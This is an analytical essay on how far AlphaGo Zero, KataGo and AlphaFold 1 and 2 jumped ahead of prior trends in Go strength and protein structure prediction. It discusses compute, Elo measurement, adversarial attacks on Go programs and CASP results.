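The main change was to use tree search as the teacher. For each move in a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded what share of them went through each option. Those shares were usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search had looked ahead. Training then moved the network towards the search's choices and the final result. If the network gave a move a 20% chance but half the simulations went through it, training pushed the 20% towards 50%. The improved network made the next search stronger, which in turn gave it better examples. For each position, training tried to minimise this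 quantity:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the share of simulations and p is the network's probability. The last term discourages large weights (θ), which helps stop the network memorising its examples.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After three days it beat that version 100–0, running on four of Google's chips while the older program used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, which reached the 5,185 rating. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

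Learning without human games explains little of AlphaGo Zero's gain in strength, though it attracted much of the attention. Master, which used almost the same method but started from human games, was only 327 points behind. The design of the network mattered more. In tests by Silver and colleagues, switching to a residual network added more than 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, were developed for image recognition. Tristan Cazenave, a French researcher, was also trying them in Go at about the same time, so at least one of these improvements was available to others.

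DeepMind used about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to generate the games in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, about as many as OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. The run produced 29 million games. At roughly 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the network evaluated about nine trillion positions, and each evaluation took about 34 billion operations. The tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI found in training compute ended with AlphaGo Zero, and the field did not keep up that pace over the next three years.

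In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero allowed for draws and did not use the board's symmetries. It also always generated games with its newest network, whereas AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only if the new one won more than 55% of its games against the current best. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Christiano's calculation used a stronger version, trained for 40 days.

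### How quickly others caught up

Rivals caught up much sooner than the old trend implied. Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, won a leading computer Go tournament in March 2017. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, after giving him a two-stone head start. Tencent kept the code private, so outsiders can't say what the program cost. Late in 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, started Leela Zero, a public copy of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained on their own computers. Facebook built its own version, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the top 30.

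KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, shows how far the price of training a strong Go program fell. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. At a typical cloud price of about $3 an hour, that training would cost roughly $37,000. Even at its maximum theoretical speed, a V100 would need about 28,000 days to repeat AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run. The comparison is loose because DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody could play KataGo against it.

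DeepMind's lead over its rivals was therefore probably a year or two, far shorter than its lead over the trend. The rivals could follow DeepMind's published method, and working out that method may have been the hardest part, but they did not need DeepMind's budget to use it.

### Stones and Elo points

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones because someone could search the past for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He considered Elo the obvious choice, and going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years seemed to him a huge leap. He also wondered whether the older programs had earned their amateur ranks under unusually favourable conditions, such as fast games.

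Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to what one stone is worth among amateurs. He added that the graph of past progress was made before AlphaGo. This answers the objection about hindsight, but it doesn't settle whether a stone is worth the same number of Elo points at every level of play.

DeepMind's own tests suggest that an extra move is worth more rating points to a stronger program. Four handicap stones, which amounted to three extra moves under DeepMind's rules, raised Pachi's rating by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. An extra move was therefore worth about 150 points to Pachi, the weakest of the three, and about 200 to Crazy Stone, the strongest. It could be worth much more to players far better than Crazy Stone.

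In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by eleven and a half points (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*). *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 rating points above the best humans, and KataGo is probably at least as strong. With a gap of 1,500 rating points, a human should win about one even game in 5,600. By computer-go.info's conversion, two stones are worth one and a half ranks, so each rank would have to be worth around 1,000 rating points to make the match close.

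AlphaGo's jump nearly disappears when measured in actual handicaps. Crazy Stone beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap in 2013. Adding that gap to the one between Shin and KataGo puts the KataGo of 2026 only about five stones above the best program of 2013. If programs had improved by one stone a year, they would have reached that level by 2018, a few months after AlphaGo Zero.

That conclusion is too strong. Crazy Stone's opponent, Yoshio Ishida, was in his sixties, so the true gap in 2013 was larger. The conditions of the 2026 match also favoured Shin, who had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns, as 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Three games are also too few to prove much. The match is still a good reason to distrust the top of the Elo scale. Silver and colleagues used the matches with Fan and Lee to tie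 their programs' ratings to human ratings, because self-play alone would have made AlphaGo's unrealistically high. They did not use Master's 60 online wins in the same way, so the ratings of Master and AlphaGo Zero are based on games between DeepMind's own programs.

### Beating KataGo with bad moves

Elo ratings also assume that a player who usually beats a strong opponent will beat a weak one too. Wang and colleagues built a program that beats KataGo but loses to weaker players. They trained it only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early version won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this, the program learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring, a danger KataGo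 doesn't detect until too late.

This attacker beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make it far stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million. Under the Elo formula, a 97% win rate implies a lead of about 600 points over KataGo, but the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its strategy and can beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also works on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art.

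Attempts to fix the problem have so far made attacks harder without stopping them. Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, which worked against the original attacker but not against new ones. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that one new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained another that won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the last attacker still won 42% at the same number of simulations. When they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that relates all parts of the board to one another directly, it lost 78% of games to a new version of the ring attack.

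Nobody outside DeepMind could attack AlphaGo Zero itself, but it probably had similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack on a replica of AlphaZero that won 65% of games at 800 simulations a move. Strong players had exploited the hand-written programs of the 1990s in much the same way.

This means that a rating describes strength against ordinary opponents, and the ratings of Master and AlphaGo Zero are the least tied to such opponents. AlphaGo's wins still stand against professionals, who were trying to beat it by playing good Go. The most reliable part of the jump is the rise from Crazy Stone to the version that beat Lee, which is supported by human matches. That rise was 1,810 points in about a year, which put AlphaGo roughly eight years ahead of the long-run trend. The extra hardware it played on accounts for one or two of those years.

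## AlphaFold's first entry in the protein structure contest, 2018

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and won the hardest category by an unusually wide margin. Dozens of university groups were already working on protein structure prediction, far more people than had worked on computer Go. Progress had stalled for a long time here too, but those groups had restarted it before DeepMind arrived.

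### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, or residues once they are in the chain. Biologists can read the order of the residues, called the sequence, from DNA. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory is slow and difficult, so researchers have tried for decades to predict it from the sequence alone.

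By 2018 the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of measured structures, had about 146,000 entries, many of them nearly identical. If a new protein's sequence resembles one in the collection, a program can start from the known structure and adjust it. The difficult cases, called free modelling targets, have no usable similar structure.

CASP has tested protein structure predictions every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they expect to publish soon, and the organisers post only the sequences. The results are hard to dispute because nobody can tune a program to fit answers that are not yet public. Automated programs have 72 hours to respond and other entrants have three weeks (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured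 structures without knowing who made them, and they can't compete in the parts they judge (CASP, *13th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*). In 2018, 98 groups from 21 countries sent in more than 57,000 predictions.

### How GDT_TS works

To compute GDT_TS, a program lays the predicted backbone over the measured one and counts the residues that are within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions. It tries different ways of lining up the two structures and keeps the highest count. It then does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is the average of the four percentages:

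GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If a prediction for a 100-residue protein puts 30 residues within 1 ångström of their true positions, 50 within 2, 70 within 4 and 90 within 8, its GDT_TS is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) ÷ 4, or 60. The last ten residues lower the score by the same amount whether they are 9 ångströms out or 90. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* gives this tolerance as the reason assessors have used the score since 1998. If they used an average error instead, one badly placed loop could give an otherwise good prediction a poor score.

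A random prediction typically scores between 20 and 30. A prediction that scores above about 50 usually has the right overall shape, and one above about 75 usually has many of the atomic details right too. A stricter version, GDT_HA, halves all four distance cutoffs. If ten residues in the example were within half an ångström, its GDT_HA would be only 40.

### The plateau and its end

The first few contests brought rapid improvement from a very low starting point, but progress then nearly stopped. In the essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who competed that year with his own method, describes roughly ten years of flat scores on free modelling targets before the 2012 contest. He sees faint signs of progress in 2014 and a substantial advance in 2016.

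Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include the contest's organisers, date the change later. They plotted the best prediction for each target, including the easier ones, and found very limited overall improvement in most recent contests before 2018. But Abriata and Dal Peraro, who judged the free modelling targets, agreed with AlQuraishi. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, they called 2016 and 2018 "2 consecutive huge transformations".

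The clearest evidence that the plateau was ending comes from a separate CASP test, in which programs predict which residues touch. Two residues can be far apart on the chain but side by side once it folds. If one of them mutates and gains a positive charge, the pair may stay in contact only if the other becomes negative. Related proteins build up many such paired changes as they evolve, so a program can predict contacts by lining up the sequences of hundreds of related proteins and looking for positions that change together.

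Researchers had this idea more than 20 years before it worked well. Their early methods could not separate direct links from indirect ones. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Researchers solved this by fitting a statistical model to all the pairs at once, which removes the link between A and C once B is accounted for.

CASP usually scores only a program's most confident predictions of contact between residues at least 24 positions apart on the chain. It scores one prediction for every five residues in the protein, so a protein with 150 residues gets 30. A prediction is correct if the two residues are within 8 ångströms of each other. The table gives the best group's average on free modelling targets.

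| Contest | Year | Best precision | Correct contacts out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP10 | 2012 | 21% | 6 |
| CASP11 | 2014 | 27% | 8 |
| CASP12 | 2016 | 47% | 14 |
| CASP13 | 2018 | 70% | 21 |

The gain in 2014 came from one group, led by David Jones at University College London. Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2018) found in *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* that 26 groups in 2016 beat the best result of 2014, and credited the improvement to better statistics, machine learning and the growth of sequence databases. Kryshtafovych and colleagues rank the 2016 result, in which DeepMind had no part, among the largest improvements in any measure at any CASP.

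The rise to 70% came from deep neural networks. A table of which residues touch looks like a black-and-white image, so researchers could borrow networks designed for image recognition. Jinbo Xu's group did this with a residual network, the design that later helped AlphaGo Zero, in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2017). By 2018 the approach had spread so widely that the 2016 winner would have finished outside the top third, according to *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, 2019). The two best-ranked contact predictors in 2018 came from Xu's group and from a team that included Yang Zhang, whose programs were among the strongest at predicting whole structures.

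### How the first AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold started from the same evidence as its rivals but predicted distances between residues instead of contacts. Knowing that two residues are probably 12 ångströms apart is more useful than knowing only that they don't touch. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with four main steps.

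1. **Collect related sequences.** The program searches a public database for relatives of the target protein, lines them up and measures how strongly each pair of positions changes together.
2. **Predict distances.** A residual network takes these measurements and considers every pair of residues. It divides the range from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 equal intervals and gives a probability for each.
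3. **Turn the probabilities into a potential.** The potential is a single number for any shape the protein might take, and it is low when the distances in that shape are ones the network considers likely.
4. **Minimise the potential.** The program starts with a rough shape and adjusts it until the potential stops falling.

Leaving out two smaller terms, the potential is:

potential = − Σ log (P ÷ R)

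The sum runs over all pairs of residues. P is the probability the network gives to the pair's distance in the current shape. R is the probability from a second network that is given the protein's length but not its sequence. Dividing by R stops the program from rewarding distances that are common in all proteins.

Suppose the main network gives a pair of residues a 50% chance of being about 6 ångströms apart and a 1% chance of being about 15 apart, while the second network gives each distance 5%. Using natural logarithms, the pair contributes −2.3 to the potential at 6 ångströms and +1.6 at 15. Moving the residues from 15 to 6 ångströms apart therefore lowers the potential by 3.9, unless it pushes other pairs to unlikely distances.

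The smaller terms favour plausible backbone angles and keep atoms from overlapping. The overlap term came from Rosetta, a long-established academic program.

Two angles per residue are enough to describe the backbone, so a protein with 155 residues has 310 angles to set. The program uses gradient descent: it calculates which way to turn each angle to lower the potential, turns them all slightly and repeats. This can get stuck in a shape that no small change improves, so DeepMind ran it 5,000 times for each protein in the contest, from different starting shapes, and preferred the result with the lowest potential.

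Most successful programs had used a more laborious search, which makes thousands of random changes to short pieces of the chain and mostly keeps the ones that help. DeepMind began the 2018 contest with this kind of search, but partway through, its researchers found that gradient descent did better and switched. AlQuraishi thinks the habit of feeding contacts into a complicated folding program was so entrenched that most people, including DeepMind's team, could not see it was unnecessary.

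Later tests by Senior and colleagues support the view that the predicted distances contributed most to AlphaFold's accuracy. They used the TM score, which rates how well two backbones match on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 suggests the same overall fold. AlphaFold averaged about 0.64 on their test proteins and 0.27 without the distance predictions. Dropping the correction by R reduced accuracy only slightly, although AlQuraishi, writing just after the contest, had thought its effect was large.

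Training the final system took little computing by DeepMind's standards. AlphaFold averaged the predictions of four networks, each of which took about five days to train on eight graphics processors. If all four took equally long, the total was 160 processor-days, about a ninth of what DeepMind used to train AlphaGo's main networks. A university group could have afforded that. The total excludes the designs that DeepMind tried and abandoned, which may have taken more computing.

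### The 2018 results

The assessors ranked groups by adding up how many standard deviations each of their predictions was above or below the average for its target. The table compares AlphaFold with the next best group. The second and third rows include 12 borderline targets, for which a similar known structure existed but was hard to find.

| Measure | AlphaFold | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
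| Total score on free modelling targets | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Total score including borderline targets | 68.3 | 48.2 |
| Accurate structures (TM score of 0.7 or more) out of 43 | 24 | 14 |

Zhang's group came second. AlphaFold also did well on targets with a known relative, although it did not use the relative's structure. On these targets, it came first when the assessors counted the best of each group's five attempts and fourth when they counted only the attempt each group listed first.

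AlphaFold's advantage seems to have come from how it used the evidence, because its contact predictions were not far ahead of its rivals'. *Deep Learning distance, torsion and score predictions for de novo structure modelling*, DeepMind's slides for the CASP meeting by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, reports a precision of 57.9% on a longer list of contacts in free modelling targets. The slides show a difference of +0.1 beside that figure, apparently the lead over the best rival. Senior and colleagues later recalculated the comparison and put AlphaFold's contacts ahead of those from the two top-ranked predictors. Even so, a small lead in contacts would not by itself explain 24 accurate structures against 14.

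Other groups improved too. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the average for the six best groups on each target rose almost as much as the single best predictions did. Many groups came close to atomic accuracy on 12 of the hard targets. Six groups outside the top five, including Jones's and Xu's, each produced the best prediction for at least one target. AlQuraishi noticed that even programs unchanged since 2016 did better, probably because the sequence databases had grown.

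AlphaFold relied on those databases too. On targets from 2016, one of its networks got 51% of contacts right with information from related sequences and 14% without it. The problem was still largely unsolved for proteins with few known relatives.

### How far ahead of the trend?

AlQuraishi called AlphaFold's gain "two CASPs in one", or more precisely about 1.8. He divided the gain on free modelling targets by the average rise in GDT_TS per contest between 2012 and 2016. Zhang's group, in second place, had improved by almost exactly one average rise.

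The contests are two years apart, so AlphaFold made about 3.6 years of progress in two years. That is a jump of 1.6 years, too small for even AI Impacts' moderate category. The jump would be enormous if measured against the flat decade before 2012, but it makes little sense to credit DeepMind with an acceleration that began before it entered the contest.

AlQuraishi's figures also suggest that the 2016 advance was about as large as AlphaFold's. The average he used combines a tiny gain in 2014 with a big one in 2016. If the 2014 gain was close to zero, the average is about half the 2016 gain, so AlphaFold's gain, at 1.8 times the average, was roughly nine-tenths of the 2016 gain. AlQuraishi makes a similar comparison directly, and remarks that the earlier advance generated few if any headlines.

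He warned readers to treat the calculation with great caution, since it rests on three contests whose targets may have differed in difficulty. The difference in difficulty is probably a minor concern, because Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that average difficulty varied very little across the three most recent contests. A more serious weakness is that the baseline consists of only two gains, one tiny and one large.

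### Ten people against hundreds

AlQuraishi's essay is best known for criticizing his own field. He estimated that dozens of academic groups, with researchers numbering in the low hundreds, worked on protein structure prediction. A DeepMind team of about ten beat them all. He called this a serious indictment of academic science and blamed two things.

One was secrecy, as groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest was over, so the field shared what it knew only once every two years. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a method that also predicted distances, apparently developed independently of DeepMind. It kept only the most likely distance for each pair and used a simple folding program. Zhang used plain contacts but had a sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thought that the two groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled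 AlphaFold, and that without DeepMind the field might have combined their advances by the 2020 contest. He calls this highly speculative, but like his other calculation, it puts DeepMind up to two years ahead.

The other problem was a lack of software engineers, whom university laboratories rarely hire at competitive salaries. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple, good ideas and half to the engineering of its network. He also doubted that DeepMind would have found those ideas without the staff and computing power to try many designs quickly.

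Comparing ten people with hundreds is somewhat unfair to the universities, because DeepMind's team built on their statistical methods, their software and a public database of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. The team also had help from David Jones, an author of the AlphaFold paper whose group had led contact prediction in 2014. AlphaGo's team had similarly included experts in computer Go.

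AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies. He wrote that they had hundreds of thousands of employees and more to gain from protein structures than Google's parent company did, yet had spent virtually nothing on predicting them. He compared AlphaFold's win to a drug company entering an image-recognition contest and beating every technology firm. He conceded that some drug companies might have had secret programs, but he knew the industry well and had seen no sign of any.

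His essay also contains a partial defence of the companies. Designing a drug requires an accuracy of about 1 ångström in the small pocket where the drug binds, and AlQuraishi was unsure whether the 2018 contest had brought detectable progress toward that. A company that cared only about new drugs could reasonably have decided that predicting a protein's rough shape wasn't yet worth paying for. But this doesn't explain why so few companies invested in making the predictions accurate enough for drug design.

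AlQuraishi asks how such an important problem could be "so badly neglected". Protein structure prediction was neglected in the sense that no well-funded group had taken it up. No university laboratory could put ten people, including professional engineers, on a single system and have them share results every day, and the companies that could afford to had not tried. Unlike Go, the problem had enough people working on it, and computing power was not obviously the obstacle, given how little the final networks needed for training.

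He was unsure whether DeepMind could repeat its success. If progress continued at the new pace, he expected programs to predict the overall shape of most proteins within about four years, with an average GDT_TS of around 85. But he saw no particular reason to expect that pace to continue without new ideas, and he suspected that others had left the meeting too optimistic. He wrote that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and that its engineering might not bring the same benefit again.

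## AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and the contests since

DeepMind entered a completely redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, in the 2020 contest, CASP14. It predicted the structures of most single protein chains about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. In 2018, AlQuraishi had expected this accuracy to take another ten years.

### The 2020 results

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on free modelling targets, according to DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaFold* (2020). A score of 100 is almost impossible because the measured structures also contain errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical limit at about 90 in the organisers' report on the contest, and AlphaFold 2 exceeded that on nearly two-thirds of its targets.

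The table compares AlphaFold 2 with the next best group. The errors come from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* and the ranking scores from *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (both Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| Median backbone error | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
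| Total score in the assessors' ranking | 244.0 | 90.8 |

These errors exclude the worst-placed 5% of residues in each protein. With every residue included, AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error was about 1.6 ångströms, slightly more than the width of a carbon atom.

The runner-up was David Baker's group at the University of Washington. Its predictions were good by the standards of any earlier contest, but on all but four targets, no other entrant beat AlphaFold 2. The gap was widest on the hardest proteins, where AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 and got most details right, while the second-best predictions scored below 60 and captured little more than the overall shape.

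The results were so good that the assessors, who knew the entrant only as group 427, wondered whether it had cheated. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts a meeting in August 2020 at which one of them, Nick Grishin, said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, then supplied an extra target whose answer could not have been leaked, a membrane protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for almost ten years. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80 and the next best about 55, and Lupas's group used AlphaFold 2's models to solve the structure.

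AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring chains affect the shape, and the entrants had no information about those chains. Laboratories had measured the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which often gives less precise structures. For one of those two, the best predictions fitted the raw experimental data better than the official structure did.

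### Three years early or nine

*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives the best median score on free modelling targets as about 40 in 2016, 58.9 in 2018 with the first AlphaFold, and 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. The first AlphaFold gained about 19 points, and AlphaFold 2 gained another 28.1.

How many contests' worth of progress this represents depends on the earlier rate of improvement. AlQuraishi estimated that the 2018 gain was 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. If the 2018 gain was 18.9 points, the earlier average was 10.5. But two gains of that size would put the 2012 median at 19, no better than a random prediction, so 10.5 is probably too high. If the 2012 median was 30, still barely better than random, the average gain was 5 points.

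| Assumed rise per contest | 2018 gain, in contests | 2018 jump | 2020 gain, in contests | 2020 jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 points | 1.8 | 1.6 years | 2.7 | 3.4 years |
| 5 points | 3.8 | 5.6 years | 5.6 | 9.2 years |

Even the larger figure falls just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. With the 5-point baseline, though, DeepMind's two entries together made about 19 years of progress in four years. That 15-year lead is close to AlphaGo Zero's lead in Go. Some of the 2018 gain would have come without DeepMind, since other groups were improving too.

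The calculation probably understates the 2020 jump, because the assessors judged that year's targets to be the hardest so far and because GDT_TS has a practical limit of 90. AlphaFold 2 covered nine-tenths of the distance from 58.9 to that limit, so even a perfect program could not have gained many more points.

Forecasts provide a check that doesn't depend on the scale. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalls that after the 2018 contest he expected most targets to pass 90 only in the late 2020s, which makes AlphaFold 2 about eight years early. He had also expected a median backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and notes that the second-placed group in 2020 was roughly on track for that. His forecast was reasonable for the field, and only DeepMind was far ahead of it.

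The rest of the field also did well. Several groups overtook the first AlphaFold, and fully automatic servers roughly matched the best predictions of 2018. Some of that progress drew on DeepMind's work. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, an account by a doctoral student who attended the meeting, reports that the leading academic groups had adopted many of the first AlphaFold's ideas.

### How the network works

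The first AlphaFold predicted distances and then, in a separate step, found a shape that fit them. AlphaFold 2 performs nearly every step in one network, which takes in sequences and outputs atom positions. Training can therefore adjust every part of the network to make the final structure more accurate.

Like its predecessor, the program starts by lining up related sequences, with each sequence in its own row and matching residues in the same column. If laboratories have measured the structure of a relative, the program uses that too. It then keeps two tables. One is the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of residues in the target, which makes 22,500 entries for a protein with 150 residues. Each entry stores what the network has calculated so far about the two residues' relative positions.

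A stack of 48 blocks, called Evoformers, updates both tables again and again. Each block relies on attention, a technique from language models that lets every item in a list draw information from every other item, in proportions that depend on the content. For each residue, the network computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of information that residue i takes from residue j is:

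share = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ + bᵢⱼ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all residues

Here qᵢ is the query of residue i, kⱼ is the key of residue j, and bᵢⱼ is a number from the pair table. Residue i then receives a blend of the other residues' values in these proportions. If it can draw on three others, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, it takes 79% of its information from the first and 11% from each of the others. If the pair table adds 2 to the second residue's score because that residue is probably close by, the shares become 47%, 47% and 6%.

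The pair table thus influences how the network reads the alignment, and the alignment also changes the pair table. In every block, the network multiplies together the entries for each pair of columns in the alignment, adds up the results over all the sequences and uses the sum to update the pair table. Two positions that tend to mutate together therefore change the entry for that pair. Earlier programs did this step only once, before they began predicting the structure, so a better guess about the structure could not improve how they read the sequences.

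The distances in the pair table also have to be geometrically consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes the pair, which pushes the entries towards distances that can exist together in three dimensions.

A second part of the network, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds. It ignores the links between residues during these rounds, because otherwise correcting one loop would mean moving everything attached to it. A final clean-up restores proper bonds, with almost no effect on accuracy.

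The program then feeds its results back in and runs the whole network again, which DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks produce 192 successive versions of the structure. Jumper and colleagues trained extra modules to display these versions. For one easy protein, the network found the right shape within a few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the pieces several times and needed almost its full depth.

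During training, the program lines up the predicted and true structures on one residue, measures how far every atom is from its true position, and repeats this for every residue. The main training error is the average of those distances, with large ones capped. This error penalises mirror images, even though they have the same distances between residues as the real structure. The network also has to fill in hidden residues in the alignment, so it learns how related sequences vary without anyone specifying which statistics matter.

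The public collection of measured structures is small for a network of this kind, so DeepMind made more training examples. It trained one version of AlphaFold 2, used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 proteins that had not been measured, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from measured structures. To stop the new network from copying the old one, DeepMind gave it shorter stretches of protein and fewer related sequences.

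### One idea or many?

Jumper and colleagues also trained versions of the network with individual parts removed, and concluded that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. Recycling helped markedly and added little training time. Training on the network's own predictions helped considerably, though the network reached high accuracy without this step. Either of the two methods for updating the triangles was enough to produce accurate structures, but using both worked better.

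The supply of sequences mattered less than one might expect. AlphaFold 2 used two large databases that include sequences from soil, seawater and other environments. Removing either one alone lowered the average GDT_TS by less than a point, while removing both lowered it by 6.1, mostly because a few proteins lost more than 20. DeepMind had compiled one of the databases itself, but it was public and several rivals used it, so private data can't explain AlphaFold 2's lead.

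Many of the ideas in AlphaFold 2 had precedents at universities. AlQuraishi had built a network that predicted structure directly from sequence, and John Ingraham and colleagues developed another around the same time. Neither was competitive, partly because they made little use of related sequences. AlQuraishi had also spent two years on a method similar to DeepMind's for refining structures in three dimensions, but he writes that the computing it required slowed him down.

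Some of the accuracy came from troubleshooting during the contest. One target was an enzyme of 2,180 residues, and the organisers also set nine of its sections as separate targets. AlphaFold 2 averaged only 67.4 when it predicted these sections one by one, because some had too few known relatives. Predicting the whole chain at once raised the average to 76.7, but parts of the protein came out unfolded. Jumper and colleagues combined the two approaches by hand and submitted predictions that averaged 85.4. They then found that training the network on longer stretches of protein fixed the problem without manual work and gave an average of 86.5. They used the improved network for later targets.

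### What it cost, and how quickly others followed

By the 2020 contest, DeepMind had worked on protein structure for four years. Its team grew from about ten people in 2018 to the 34 listed on the 2021 paper. They included David Silver, who had worked on AlphaGo, and Martin Steinegger, a university specialist in searching sequence databases.

Each network trained for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own chips. DeepMind considered that equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, so one network took 1,100 to 2,200 graphics-processor days. That is about what AlphaGo's main networks needed, and at least seven times as much as all four networks of the first AlphaFold. Even at the chips' maximum speed, the training would have taken about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, a fortieth of what DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

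The Oxford Protein Informatics Group estimated that repeating AlphaFold 2's training on rented machines would cost between $25,000 and $200,000. The failed designs and test runs would have cost much more, and the group put the total at probably several million dollars. Baker's and Zhang's groups each trained their programs on about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks. A test that took one of these two groups a month would have taken DeepMind about a day.

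In June 2021, before DeepMind had published its method, Baker's group released RoseTTAFold, a network that also processes an alignment, a pair table and a three-dimensional structure together. It came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy and was far better than anything else from a university. The group had little to copy, because DeepMind's talk at the 2020 meeting gave so few details that AlQuraishi publicly criticised it. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 without the training code. AlQuraishi's laboratory and its collaborators then rebuilt the program, including the training code, from the published description. Their version, OpenFold, matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2022.

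This suggests that DeepMind's money mattered mainly for finding a good design. Once the broad outline was public, a university group could approach AlphaFold 2's accuracy on a fraction of the budget. DeepMind's technical lead was short, much as it had been in Go. But without DeepMind, a university might not have found the design by 2021. AlQuraishi had some of the main ideas and still didn't expect this level of accuracy until the late 2020s.

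### AlQuraishi's verdict

The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi agreed, though he defined "solved" carefully. He judged that AlphaFold 2 could predict the structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90% of the time, if it had related sequences to work from. Proteins that bind metals or only take shape inside a complex were still difficult. He considered these engineering problems, meaning that experts knew roughly what to do, though it might take a long time. How a chain physically folds, step by step, remained an open scientific question, and AlphaFold 2 had little bearing on it.

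People often compared AlphaFold 2's result to AlexNet's success in image recognition, but AlQuraishi thought this understated the advance. He considered Xu's 2016 work on predicting contacts the nearest equivalent to AlexNet, and thought AlphaFold 2 was more like having the image recognition of 2020 in 2012.

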